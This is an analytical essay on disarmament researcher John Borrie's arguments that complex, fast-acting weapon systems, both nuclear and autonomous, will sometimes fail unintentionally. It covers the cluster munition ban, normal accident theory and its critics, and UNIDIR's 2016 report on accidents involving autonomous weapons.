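# John Borrie on accidents in autonomous and nuclear weapons

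## John Borrie's career and the humanitarian approach to disarmament

John Borrie is a disarmament researcher from New Zealand who has spent much of his career in Geneva, at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). He has written on landmines, cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons. Since 2014, he has repeatedly argued that complex weapon systems that react very fast will sometimes fail in ways nobody intended, and that a human supervisor alone will not prevent this. He made this case first for nuclear weapons, then for autonomous weapons in a 2016 UNIDIR report, and later for automation and artificial intelligence in nuclear command. He came to the subject from humanitarian disarmament, which judges weapons first by the harm they do to people and only then by their military or strategic value.

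Borrie, who holds a doctorate from the University of Bradford, was deputy head of New Zealand's disarmament mission in Geneva from 1999 to 2002. He then worked in the arms unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and joined UNIDIR in 2004. There he was a senior researcher and then chief of research, the title given in a profile by the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. His last known post, listed in a Chatham House profile from before August 2020, was UNIDIR's research coordinator and head of its programme on weapons of mass destruction. He was also an associate fellow at Chatham House, a London policy institute.

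UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the UN that supplies diplomats with research. Governments and foundations fund it. It does not negotiate treaties, and its authors speak for themselves, not for the UN.

### Disarmament as humanitarian action

In late 2004 UNIDIR started a project called "Disarmament as Humanitarian Action", led by Borrie and funded by Norway and the Netherlands. Arms control was doing badly at the time. States had failed to agree on binding checks for the treaty against biological weapons, and the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating forum in Geneva, could not agree on its programme of work. Progress had mostly come when negotiators paid attention to the harm weapons did to people, above all in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. In the project's first volume, *Alternative Approaches in Multilateral Decision Making*, Borrie and Martin Randin (2005) examined six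 negotiations, three on arms and one each on climate change, tobacco and migration, to see whether the successes had anything in common.

In his chapter of the second volume, *Disarmament as Humanitarian Action* (Borrie and Martin Randin, 2006), Borrie presented the humanitarian approach as a supplement to thinking about national security. He also disagreed with two common views of the landmine ban. Some campaigners saw it as the template for every later treaty, while many diplomats saw it as a one-off. Some of those diplomats reasoned that states lost nothing by giving up mines because mines had no military use. Borrie thought that mines did have military uses and that states banned them because the harm outweighed the use. If so, states can weigh other weapons in the same way.

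States usually do that weighing under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty under which they negotiate separate protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons, mines and blinding lasers. The major military powers belong to it. Its members decide by consensus, so a state that wants to keep a weapon can block a rule against it.

### Cluster munitions and the burden of proof

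A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters many smaller explosive charges, called submunitions, over a wide area. One French artillery shell held 63 submunitions and covered at least 10,000 square metres. Civilians are in danger during the attack because the area is so large, and for years afterwards because some submunitions fail to explode and remain live in fields and orchards.

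Sweden and six other states proposed a ban on anti-personnel cluster munitions in 1974, but the proposal failed. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history of the eventual treaty, draws on about 90 interviews and gives the lack of evidence as a major reason for that failure. The proposal was mainly about injuries to soldiers, few countries had the weapon, and the public knew of civilian harm in South-East Asia largely from eyewitnesses whom governments found easy to dismiss.

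The first step in the method is to document what the weapon does to people. After the Kosovo war of 1999, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch recorded the harm from unexploded submunitions there. Deminers, doctors and survivors added evidence from other countries. Then, in the last days of the 2006 war in southern Lebanon, Israel fired cluster munitions on a massive scale into an area of villages and farms. Researchers could study the effects without the cooperation of the armies involved. This mattered because the armies had until then been the main source of claims about how well the weapon worked.

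The second step is to test the claims of military need. Experts at the CCW often defended cluster munitions with scenarios. In one, an anti-aircraft weapon stands on a dam above a village, and cluster munitions are the humane choice because a large bomb might breach the dam and kill everyone below. Borrie answers that one can invent such a scenario for any weapon, including nerve gas and poison-tipped darts, which states ban anyway. He argues that usefulness in a selected case does not make a weapon acceptable, but he does not conclude that cluster munitions are useless.

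Several governments also argued that newer models were safe because they had a self-destruct mechanism, and some people would have accepted a failure rate of one per cent. Even at that rate, a hundred of the French shells would leave about 63 live charges behind. Failure rates in war also differed from those in tests. A Norwegian defence scientist, a former British army officer and Norwegian People's Aid studied how the Israeli M-85, which had a self-destruct mechanism, had performed in Lebanon. Their 2007 report badly damaged the case for such models. Some diplomats and officers complained about its sample size and special conditions in Lebanon, but Borrie notes that they never produced a persuasive counter-analysis.

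The third step is to make those who want the weapon justify it. In November 2006 the CCW could agree only to discuss cluster munitions further, so Norway invited willing states to Oslo. There, in February 2007, 46 states promised a treaty against cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", without having agreed which ones those were. Several European governments expected the treaty to sort the weapons into good and bad types, which would let them keep their newer stocks. Campaigners wanted to define the weapon broadly, ban it, and then let any state that wanted an exception show that its model did not cause the harm. This approach largely prevailed. The campaigners therefore did not have to prove which weapons should be banned, and could instead demand evidence from Germany, Japan or the United Kingdom and criticise it.

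In May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin. It covers almost all submunition weapons, including the M-85. The negotiators exempted a few artillery rounds with advanced sensors because they were satisfied that these rounds would not have the same effects.

This account warrants some caution. Borrie discloses that he attended many of the events, that the states running the process used him as a sounding board, and that Norway, which had launched the process, paid for the book. He also doubts that anyone can rank the causes of the treaty, since chance played a part and participants tend to credit their own contributions. The three steps describe what happened in two successful campaigns, but this does not show that they work in general.

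The case does bear directly on his later work, though, because much of the harm that led to the ban was unintended. It came from submunitions that failed to explode as designed, at a rate that tests had not predicted.

### The missing military powers

Brazil, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States did not join the treaty. Critics usually object that these are the states that matter most, and that a ban among states that would rarely have used the weapon anyway would not protect many civilians.

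Borrie replies that a ban should be judged by whether harm falls, regardless of who has signed, and that it can stigmatise a weapon even among states that reject it. His best evidence is the Mine Ban Treaty, which had 156 members by 2009. By then the production, transfer and use of anti-personnel mines had largely stopped, although China, Russia and the United States had never joined. His evidence for cluster munitions is weaker. Russia and Georgia both used them in their August 2008 war and denied it, though Georgia later admitted its use. Borrie reads the denials as a sign of stigma. He may be right, but the stigma did not stop either army from using the weapons, and he himself calls the record "a little mixed".

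Later events have weakened the reply. Russia has used cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine since 2022, the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the convention in 2025. The absent powers also had some influence over the text, since US allies insisted on an article that lets members fight alongside states that still use the weapon. Stigma probably makes using a weapon more politically damaging, and it keeps member states' stocks out of circulation. It does not seem to hold back a government that thinks it is fighting for survival or cares little about its reputation.

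### Autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

Borrie next applied the approach to explosive weapons in general. He led UNIDIR's project "Discourse on Explosive Weapons", according to the ICRC, and *Unacceptable Harm* already ends on the subject. All bombs and shells share, to some degree, the two problems of cluster munitions, wide blast and unexploded remains. Borrie took up the British group Landmine Action's argument that governments do not police their own citizens with explosive weapons, because too many bystanders would die, yet use them in other people's cities. He wanted states to collect data on the results and publish the conditions under which they consider such use acceptable.

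Autonomous weapons are harder to fit into this pattern because there is no single object to ban and little recorded harm. UNIDIR began a project on them in 2013, and Borrie was a member of its expert group. The project's first paper, *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), describes a spectrum that runs from remote-controlled machines, such as most drones, where a person makes the decisions, to autonomous systems, which choose their actions by assessing their surroundings. Automated systems, which follow fixed rules, fall in between.

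In this debate, an autonomous weapon system is one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has launched it or switched it on. Garcia (2015) reports that Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, also emphasized the machine's "choice" of target and of lethal force. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles, is hard to classify under these definitions. It follows preset rules, as an automated system does, but it can also select and fire at targets with little or no human control in real time. UNIDIR therefore advised states to put off the search for a general threshold and to ask which function is autonomous. The concern is with what the ICRC calls critical functions, which are acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets; few people object to a weapon that navigates for itself. Surroundings also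 matter, because a gun that fires at missiles over open sea is more predictable than the same technology in a city.

The most popular answer to the problem has been "meaningful human control", the proposed requirement that people keep real control over the use of force. The British organisation Article 36 coined the phrase and applied it to each individual attack. Others soon used it more loosely, according to UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014). Some take control to mean that an operator watches the system and makes every critical decision, while others think it is enough that engineers have designed the weapon to behave reliably and predictably, even if nobody approves each attack.

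The difference between these two readings matters when something goes wrong. A person who approves each attack might catch an error if there is time, but control through design fails if the design does. UNIDIR saw difficulties with both, because a machine may act exactly as its programmers predicted and still produce a surprising result in an unfamiliar place, and because machines used by two well-equipped opponents may decide faster than people can follow or intervene.

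Many states welcomed the phrase at a CCW meeting in May 2014, but they have never agreed what it requires. UNIDIR thought this might be tolerable, because the laws of war already contain undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering". The talks have also been slow. Reaching Critical Will's *January 2026 E-News* (2026) listed another session of the CCW's expert group for that March, nearly twelve years after the first meeting. The CCW's practice of deciding by consensus may not fully explain the delay. In Borrie's view, consensus made the cluster munition talks worse, but the deeper problem was that some states would not admit the weapon's danger for fear of losing it.

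### Nuclear weapons and risk

Over the same years, states extended the humanitarian approach to nuclear weapons. Norway held a conference on their humanitarian impact in Oslo in March 2013, with 128 states present. Mexico followed with one in Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria with one in Vienna that December. The series closed with a "Humanitarian Pledge" in Vienna, as a speaker at the University of Birmingham (2016) recounted. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers called such initiatives a distraction from step-by-step reductions. Borrie and Caughley (2013) examine this criticism in *After Oslo*.

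Another objection is that nuclear weapons are too different for the earlier campaigns to teach anything. The British ambassador John Duncan wrote in 2010 that the purpose of nuclear deterrence is to ensure that nobody ever uses the weapons, so there was "no read across from the bans on landmines or cluster munitions". Borrie accepts many of the differences in his chapter of *Viewing Nuclear Weapons through a Humanitarian Lens* (Borrie and Caughley, 2013), including that nuclear weapons release radiation, that they have a larger place in military doctrine, and that their owners believe strongly in deterrence. He thinks these differences make the task harder but don't fundamentally change it. Considine (2019), in *Contests of legitimacy and value*, is more doubtful. She argues that states attach a distinctive legitimacy and value to nuclear weapons, which complicates any attempt to weaken that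 legitimacy and value through a ban.

Borrie (2014) developed the case in *Humanitarian reframing of nuclear weapons and the logic of a ban*, an article in *International Affairs*. The article uses "framing", political scientists' term for a deliberate effort to create a shared understanding that moves people to act together. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Borrie, Spies and Wan later studied how far the humanitarian framing had contributed to the treaty, and identified limits as well as lessons for theories of how campaigners create new norms.

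Duncan's point about deterrence leaves out unintentional risk, the risk that a system behaves in ways its designers and operators did not intend. Deterrence, if it works, influences people who are deciding whether to use a weapon. It cannot stop a warhead from going off through a fault, and it may fail when a false alarm convinces a government that an attack has already begun.

Risk in this sense is the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in a city is one in a thousand each year and that it would kill 500,000 people. The expected loss is then 500 deaths a year, and if the chance stays the same, the probability of at least one such explosion over fifty years is about five per cent. Borrie's 2013 chapter emphasizes the consequences, which could be enormous however low the probability. But calculating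 the risk also requires an estimate of the probability, and no accidental nuclear explosion has ever happened from which to estimate it. If an official puts the chance at one in a million and a critic puts it at one in a thousand, their estimates of the risk differ a thousandfold even if they agree about the harm. Borrie's 2014 paper on nuclear weapon accidents addresses the probability.

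## Why nuclear weapon accidents cannot be ruled out, his 2014 argument

In *A Limit to Safety*, a short paper for the Vienna conference, Borrie (2014) argued that better management can lower the risk of an unintended nuclear explosion but cannot remove it. He was disputing a view held by defenders of nuclear deterrence, who often treat the probability as close to zero. They point out that no nuclear weapon has gone off in a populated area since 1945, and reason that governments take every precaution because they know how terrible the consequences would be. Borrie did not estimate the probability himself. He took his main reason from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied accidents in nuclear power stations and other hazardous industries.

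### Perrow's theory of system accidents

In every system, parts fail, people forget things and designers make mistakes, so engineers add backups and alarms, and most failures do little harm. But sometimes two or more small failures interact in a way that nobody planned for and get past the safeguards. This is a system accident, or "normal accident". Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal* that "normal" means the system cannot avoid such accidents altogether, though they may be very rare.

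Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in unplanned and hidden ways. This often happens when a part has more than one function. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in the equipment that carries the heat upsets both stages, and the operators see two problems with no obvious connection. The second is tight coupling, the absence of slack between parts. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone else can take an absent teacher's class. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people can understand a failure even though they may be unable to stop it. Perrow places nuclear power plants, nuclear weapons and military early warning among the systems that have both properties.

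The theory also depends on large numbers. Downer (2019) points out in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* that a billion-to-one coincidence becomes likely when a system gives it enough opportunities to occur. With a billion independent opportunities, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 63 per cent.

The standard example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, which Perrow described in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). The accident probably began when a faulty valve let water into a unit that purified cooling water. The plant's ordinary cooling failed, and two valves on the backup supply were closed because someone had forgotten to reopen them after a test. A relief valve on the reactor's own cooling system then opened and stuck, so cooling water kept escaping. A light in the control room indicated that the relief valve had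 closed, because it registered only the electrical signal sent to the valve and not its position.

An emergency system started pumping water in, and the operators cut its flow by about half. They had no gauge for the water covering the reactor core. They could see that a connected tank, the pressurizer, was filling up, and they feared the damage it could cause if it filled completely. So many alarms were going off that they had to silence some. They also had little time, because the steam generators in this design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in others. About two hours passed before a new arrival worked out what was wrong. Closing another valve stopped the leak, according to the National Academies, but over half of the core melted. Perrow counts four failures in all and thinks the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

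### High reliability theory and Sagan's comparison

Other researchers were more optimistic. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews, and concluded that good organisation and training can make even very hazardous technologies extremely safe. This view is called high reliability theory. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories and tested them against declassified records of American nuclear weapons. Borrie reprints Sagan's comparison, which is roughly as follows.

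| Issue | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Good design and management can prevent them | Complex, tightly coupled systems will have them |
| Safety as a goal | It comes first | It competes with other goals |
| Backup parts and people | They make the system safer | They often cause accidents |
| Who decides | People on the spot, so that they can react quickly | Complexity calls for local decisions and tight coupling for central ones |
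| Discipline | A shared culture produces the right responses | Strict military discipline conflicts with democratic values |
| Training | Constant practice keeps operations reliable | Nobody can train for events they have not imagined or find politically unacceptable |
| Learning | Organisations learn by trial and error | Blame, poor reporting and rewritten history get in the way |

The disagreement over who decides is probably the hardest to settle through extra effort. Only people close to the equipment can make sense of an unusual combination of faults, but seeing the whole system and responding at once is possible only from the centre. Perrow saw no clear solution except redesigning the system, which would make it somewhat less efficient.

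Sagan found that the American nuclear weapons complex matched the right-hand column. The military services and commands often put their own interests ahead of safety, and people frequently failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lessons.

### Borrie's case against confidence

Borrie begins with the record since 1945. He borrows Nassim Taleb's example of a turkey whose confidence in its owners grows with every feeding until just before Thanksgiving. He also mentions the outbreak of war in 1914, after a century in which Europe had seen nothing on the scale of the Napoleonic wars.

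In both examples the danger was growing unnoticed, but a record without accidents is weak evidence of safety even when the danger stays the same. If, for illustration, the chance of an unintended nuclear explosion were 1 per cent every year, independent of other years, the chance of having none in the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 would be about 44 per cent (0.99 to the power of 81). If the yearly risk were 3.6 per cent, that chance would be only 5 per cent, so one can reject any higher yearly risk with 95 per cent confidence.

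The record is much less useful for distinguishing between low risks. With a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the chance of 81 years without an explosion is about 92 per cent, only about twice as high as with a risk of 1 per cent. Yet a 1 per cent risk means an explosion about once in a hundred years on average, ten times as often as a 0.1 per cent risk. The assumption of a constant, independent risk is also unrealistic, because arsenals grew and then shrank, designers made warheads safer, and a false alarm is more dangerous in a crisis than in a calm year.

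Borrie also argues that safety conflicts with readiness. Deterrence requires sensors, communications and weapons to work together at short notice, even under attack. A lock or delay that prevents an accidental launch may also hold up an ordered one, and Borrie cites Bruce Blair's finding that the two requirements clash most in a crisis. Just as aviation authorities can create slack by keeping aircraft further apart, a nuclear command can take weapons off high alert, as some governments and experts have long urged, but it loses some readiness. Borrie thinks accidents would remain possible even then.

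He also doubts that the organisations in charge will reliably choose the safer option. In the 1970s the US Air Force resisted extra safety devices that scientists at Sandia National Laboratory wanted to put in warheads, because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons. The United States also kept its ageing, liquid-fuelled Titan missiles longer than was safe, so it could bargain them away in arms talks with the Soviet Union.

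Outsiders can check little of this, since most nuclear states publish almost nothing about their accidents. Even in the United States, the numbers vary widely. In a 2014 review of Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* in the London Review of Books, Steven Shapin reports that the Pentagon has admitted to 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, while other government experts counted 1,200 "significant" incidents between 1950 and 1968. The Pentagon kept a 245-page list of accidents and incidents secret from some of the government's nuclear safety experts. Such secrecy can make weapons less safe, because the people who could fix a fault may never hear of it.

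### Goldsboro, Damascus and the meaning of a near miss

Borrie's paper describes two American accidents. In 1961, two four-megaton hydrogen bombs fell from a damaged B-52 bomber over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One began the detonation process, and according to Borrie, a single low-voltage switch stopped it after every other safety system had failed.

In September 1980 a technician doing routine maintenance near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a tool into the silo of a Titan II missile. The tool bounced and punctured the missile, causing a fuel leak. The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety* notes that there was no plan for this. The missile exploded despite efforts to save it, and the blast threw its nine-megaton warhead, the most powerful in the American arsenal, hundreds of yards. The warhead did not detonate. The accident fits Perrow's theory only loosely, because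 its cause was clear even though the crew could not stop what followed.

Such cases are hard to interpret. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that Sagan's near misses can be read as evidence of luck or of robust defences. The switch at Goldsboro did work, and how close the accident came to a nuclear explosion depends on how often such a switch would fail in a similar crash. If it would fail one time in ten, North Carolina was very lucky, but if it would fail one time in a million, the bomb was fairly safe even in the crash. Borrie does not give this rate. Schlosser accepts part of both readings. In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Eric Schlosser's 'Command and Control' probes the safety of nukes* (2013), he says that American weapons are among the safest ever built and that the country has still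 narrowly avoided a long series of disasters.

Borrie also reprints a list of 13 incidents of near nuclear use from *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis and Pelopidas, 2014), including the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. Lewis and Pelopidas found that individuals had several times prevented disaster by using their own judgment, often against protocol. This should worry anyone who credits the system with preventing disaster, because nobody designed it to depend on people breaking protocol. The list is weaker evidence for system accidents, however, because it gives the escalation of a conflict as a cause in five of the 13 cases, such as the 1999 Kargil crisis between India and Pakistan. In those cases, the main danger was that leaders might deliberately use the weapons.

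### Leveson's engineering critique

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has studied the safety of complex systems for decades. She and her colleagues accept that complexity makes accidents more likely, but they don't think Perrow can say which industries must have them. If he were right, industries with complex, tightly coupled systems should have the worst records. But no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he rates as fairly simple, has historically been very dangerous.

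One problem is that complexity and coupling are hard to measure. Perrow defined them mostly through examples and admitted that he might have classified some systems by how often they had accidents, which would make the theory circular. Systems within one industry also differ. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately kept it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and plenty of space between aircraft.

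There are partial answers to this. Perrow cites a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in the petrochemical industry and supported his theory. He also distinguishes an accident from a catastrophe. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because other conditions, such as the wind or a crowd nearby, were missing. The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion is therefore compatible with many serious accidents involving nuclear weapons, but it suggests that something has kept those accidents from becoming worse.

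In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), Leveson writes that none of the false alarms of the past 50 years led to a loss, mostly because engineers designed nuclear command systems very conservatively. They relied on simple mechanical devices and avoided software to prevent accidental detonation. They also isolated the parts that set off the explosion from stray energy, used arming signals that an accident is unlikely to imitate, and designed vital components to stop working in conditions such as a fire.

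This is a serious objection to Borrie, since it explains the lack of nuclear disasters without relying much on luck. It applies better to warheads than to warning systems, because designers can isolate a warhead from outside signals, but a warning system has to receive them. In some false alarms, a person's judgment also mattered more than the engineering. Even for warheads, good design cannot explain the whole record. Borrie says American designers did not understand some causes of accidental detonation until at least the 1960s, so they could hardly have guarded against them earlier.

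Leveson does not expect the good record to continue by itself either. As software spreads, accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander this way. The legs produced a brief, normal signal as they unfolded during the descent. The software treated the signal as a sign of landing, as its specification required, and shut the engines down too early. Leveson recommends simpler design and better analysis of how parts interact. She is more hopeful than Borrie that engineers can control the danger, but agrees with him about where much of it comes from.

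### Hopkins on management, and Sagan's answer

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins goes further and rejects Perrow's main example. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he argues that management failures, especially failures to pass on information, readily explain the accident, as they do many other disasters.

Some of the best evidence for this is in Perrow's own account. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut the emergency water. Engineers at the company that built both reactors wanted to warn its other customers, but their memo was passed around the company for months, and the company sent the warning only after the accident at Three Mile Island. Perrow replies that such warnings stand out only in hindsight, since plants were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports a year. The new instructions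 also proved dangerous at another plant some months later and had to be changed again. He has a point about hindsight, but the memo described the mistake that the operators at Three Mile Island went on to make, and a better-run company would probably have sent the warning before the accident.

Hopkins's criticism in *The limits of normal accident theory* matters more for Borrie. Hopkins argues that the theory covers very few accidents, and that later attempts to add group interests and power to it have replaced it with a different theory. Perrow himself accepts that Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were avoidable. Much of Borrie's evidence likewise concerns failures of management, involving budgets, bargaining chips and secrecy, that people can in principle correct. His claim that nobody can eliminate the risk therefore depends on how military organisations behave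 in practice, not on a law about complex systems.

Sagan's book predates these criticisms, but its last pages contain an answer to them. Political leaders demanded that the military's nuclear weapons always work when ordered and never go off otherwise, which Peter Feaver calls the "always/never dilemma". Sagan concedes that the commands did better than anyone should reasonably have expected. He attributes the remaining problems to the inherent limits of organisational safety, not to incompetence. If he is right, better managers would help, but they would still have to satisfy both demands. This argument seems a stronger basis for Borrie's conclusion than Three Mile Island, because it does not require every nuclear accident to be a system accident.

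### Who should have to prove what

Even if accidents are inevitable, a government cannot infer from that how soon to expect one. One accidental explosion in ten years and one in 100,000 years would both fit the theory. Perrow predicted in 1981 that American nuclear plants would have another sixteen or so serious accidents or near accidents within five years, but he got that figure by projecting the industry's past record forward.

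Given this uncertainty, Borrie follows Sagan in placing the burden of proof on people who expect nuclear weapons to stay safe indefinitely. Sagan wrote that they should not point to "a perfect safety record that never really existed". Campaigners against cluster munitions had made a similar demand of governments that wanted to keep those weapons. But the campaigners could count unexploded submunitions in the fields of Lebanon, whereas the governments that own nuclear weapons hold most of the evidence on their safety.

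The record alone could never show that the risk meets a strict safety standard. A 1957 Sandia report held that the expected number of Americans killed each year by accidental nuclear explosions should be no higher than the number killed by natural disasters. A post published by the Federation of American Scientists applies this test to full-scale nuclear war and gets an acceptable risk of about 0.0005 per cent a year. On the same simple assumptions as before, it would take about 600,000 years without such a war to show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk was that low. Proof would therefore have to come from the engineering and from inspections that outsiders could trust, which nuclear states have mostly refused to allow.

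A defender of deterrence could reply that both sides should bear the burden of proof. If nuclear weapons prevent large wars, giving them up is also dangerous, and nobody can prove that a world without them would be safer. Borrie's paper does not settle which course is more dangerous. His argument is stronger against governments that call the risk negligible while withholding the evidence.

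## How autonomous weapons could fail, the 2016 UNIDIR report

Borrie was already applying the same reasoning to autonomous weapons two months before the Vienna conference. UNIDIR's *Weapons, technology and human control* (2014), the programme of a lunchtime event in New York that October, lists a fifteen-minute talk by him on catastrophic accidents in complex systems. In *Unintentional risks*, his slides for a talk in Geneva in April 2016, Borrie (2016) asked whether anyone had systematically mapped how autonomous weapons might endanger people by behaving in ways nobody intended. UNIDIR also brought together 14 experts that month, including Borrie and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

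UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) came out of these discussions. It names no author, but Borrie stated in a note to his chapter in Boulanin's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019) that he was its principal author.

The report is the fifth in a series that UNIDIR published between 2014 and 2018. Earlier papers covered the terms of the debate, meaningful human control, ethics, and weapons at sea, and later ones included primers on definitions and on artificial intelligence. UNIDIR meant the series to help diplomats think about autonomy, not to recommend particular policies.

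### Failure, accident and unintentional risk

UNIDIR takes its definition of failure from a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense. A weapon fails when it loses some intended function or cannot perform as its designers meant, whether the cause is a coding error, a confused operator or enemy jamming. A failed weapon may keep working, but very differently. An accident is a failure that causes unintended harm to people. Since these weapons are meant to cause harm, unintended harm means harm to the wrong people, or at the wrong time or place.

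Unintentional risk is broader, because it includes assumptions and procedures that make accidents more likely or worse without directly causing them. Suppose an armed drone loses its radio link. Coming down in an empty field would be a failure, while firing on an ambulance would be an accident. A training course that teaches crews never to question the drone adds to the risk before either happens.

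UNIDIR thought most of the debate at the time was too narrow because it focused on a "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody would be held responsible if a machine broke the laws of war. Those laws govern armed conflict, but a weapon can also kill someone on a peacetime patrol. Even in war, an accident may break no law, for example when an air-defence battery mistakenly shoots down an aircraft from its own side. Clear rules about who is to blame also don't prevent accidents.

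The usual definition of an autonomous weapon system may also be too narrow, because it covers only what happens after launch. UNIDIR borrows a distinction from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, between autonomy "in motion", such as robots and vehicles, and autonomy "at rest", such as software that plans or advises. Such software might one day vet or select targets before a person sees them. That person would still give the order, but would rely on information the software had shaped.

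### Hidden interactions and machine learning

In the report, UNIDIR starts from Perrow's theory and expects autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled, so that small faults can combine faster than anyone can understand them. Weapons on opposing sides may also interact with each other. The usual comparison is with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes, partly because automated trading programs reacted to one another. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, but that nobody can do the same in war.

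UNIDIR thought militaries would need machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from training data, because fixed rules could not cope with a battlefield. Machine learning makes hidden interactions harder to find. Engineers could test a trained network in many situations but could not formally prove how it would behave in all of them. A network may also learn the wrong thing. In a well-known and possibly apocryphal story, a network trained to recognise tanks had instead learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. A weapon may also meet a situation its training did not cover, such as a bus full of civilians in an area where every moving vehicle had until then been a legitimate target.

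UNIDIR cited Google's self-driving cars as a benchmark for testing. They had covered more than two million kilometres on real roads and, according to Google, still needed considerably more. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine equivalent testing for weapons. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has since covered more than 270 million driverless miles (about 435 million kilometres). Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of that distance, in which its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet on 11 November 2026 California barred the cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around the highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says that nobody was hurt, then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

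This record partly supports UNIDIR, because even far more driving did not reveal every fault in advance, and no army can rehearse a war on that scale against an enemy trying to fool the machine. But it also weakens UNIDIR's case, because it suggests that a system built partly on machine learning can be safer than people on average. If the same held for weapons, a ban could lead to more deaths, a possibility the report hardly considers.

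The report's remarks on interpretability, the study of what a trained network has learned, are also dated. In 2016, UNIDIR called the field's techniques crude. Researchers have since learned to identify many of the concepts that a network represents, although they still cannot fully explain how a large one reaches its answers. Such networks are therefore less opaque, but this progress helps less with hidden interactions. The engineers who built Three Mile Island knew what each valve was for, but the accident still surprised the plant's operators.

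### Competing goals and backup systems

Safety can also conflict with military advantage. UNIDIR gives the example of a commander who wants radio silence to surprise the enemy, and so gives up the ability to monitor the weapon and shut it down. Commanders may also not want their weapons to be very predictable, because an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. High reliability theory offers limited reassurance here, because the safety it describes depends on alert, well-trained people, and an autonomous weapon does much of its work without them.

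Some military organisations, however, manage dangerous machines well. Scharre cites the US Navy, which lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a strict programme of checks on design, materials and construction. By 2003 it had lost only one more submarine, which had not been certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could apply the same discipline to all their autonomous weapons. His doubt seems right, though it concerns armed forces more than the technology.

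UNIDIR's report claims, surprisingly, that redundancy causes accidents. Backup parts or people add to a system's complexity, and operators who trust the backup may take more risks. A backup may also share a weakness with what it backs up. Suppose a weapon has two independent safeguards, each of which fails once in 1,000 uses. Both will fail together once in a million uses. If a shared fault disables both once in 10,000 uses, joint failure becomes about 100 times more likely. Scharre describes a real case of shared weakness at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, where an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators.

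By the same arithmetic, UNIDIR overstates the point. Even with the shared fault, the two safeguards fail together about once in 10,000 uses, whereas a single safeguard fails once in 1,000. A second safeguard is therefore usually worth having, unless it adds enough complexity or complacency to cancel the gain. The danger is in believing that the two will fail together only once in a million uses.

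### Why a human supervisor may not be enough

Many experts see the human operator as the best backup. They propose human-machine teams, sometimes called "centaurs", that combine the machine's speed with the person's judgment. UNIDIR argues that such teams would not be enough on their own, though it does not reject them. A person is a poor backup if everything they know about the situation comes from the machine they are checking.

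One reason is automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output and overlook contrary evidence. Another is what the engineer David Woods calls "automation surprises". These are most likely when a machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its user does not fully understand how it works, and it gives little feedback about what it will do next. Automation can make operators' jobs harder because they must work out what the machine is doing before they can correct it.

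The loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which Scharre describes, shows how this can happen. The aircraft's speed sensors froze, and the autopilot handed control back to the pilots. Within 11 seconds they recognised that they had lost the speed readings, and the aircraft was still flying normally. But they misunderstood what it did next and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died.

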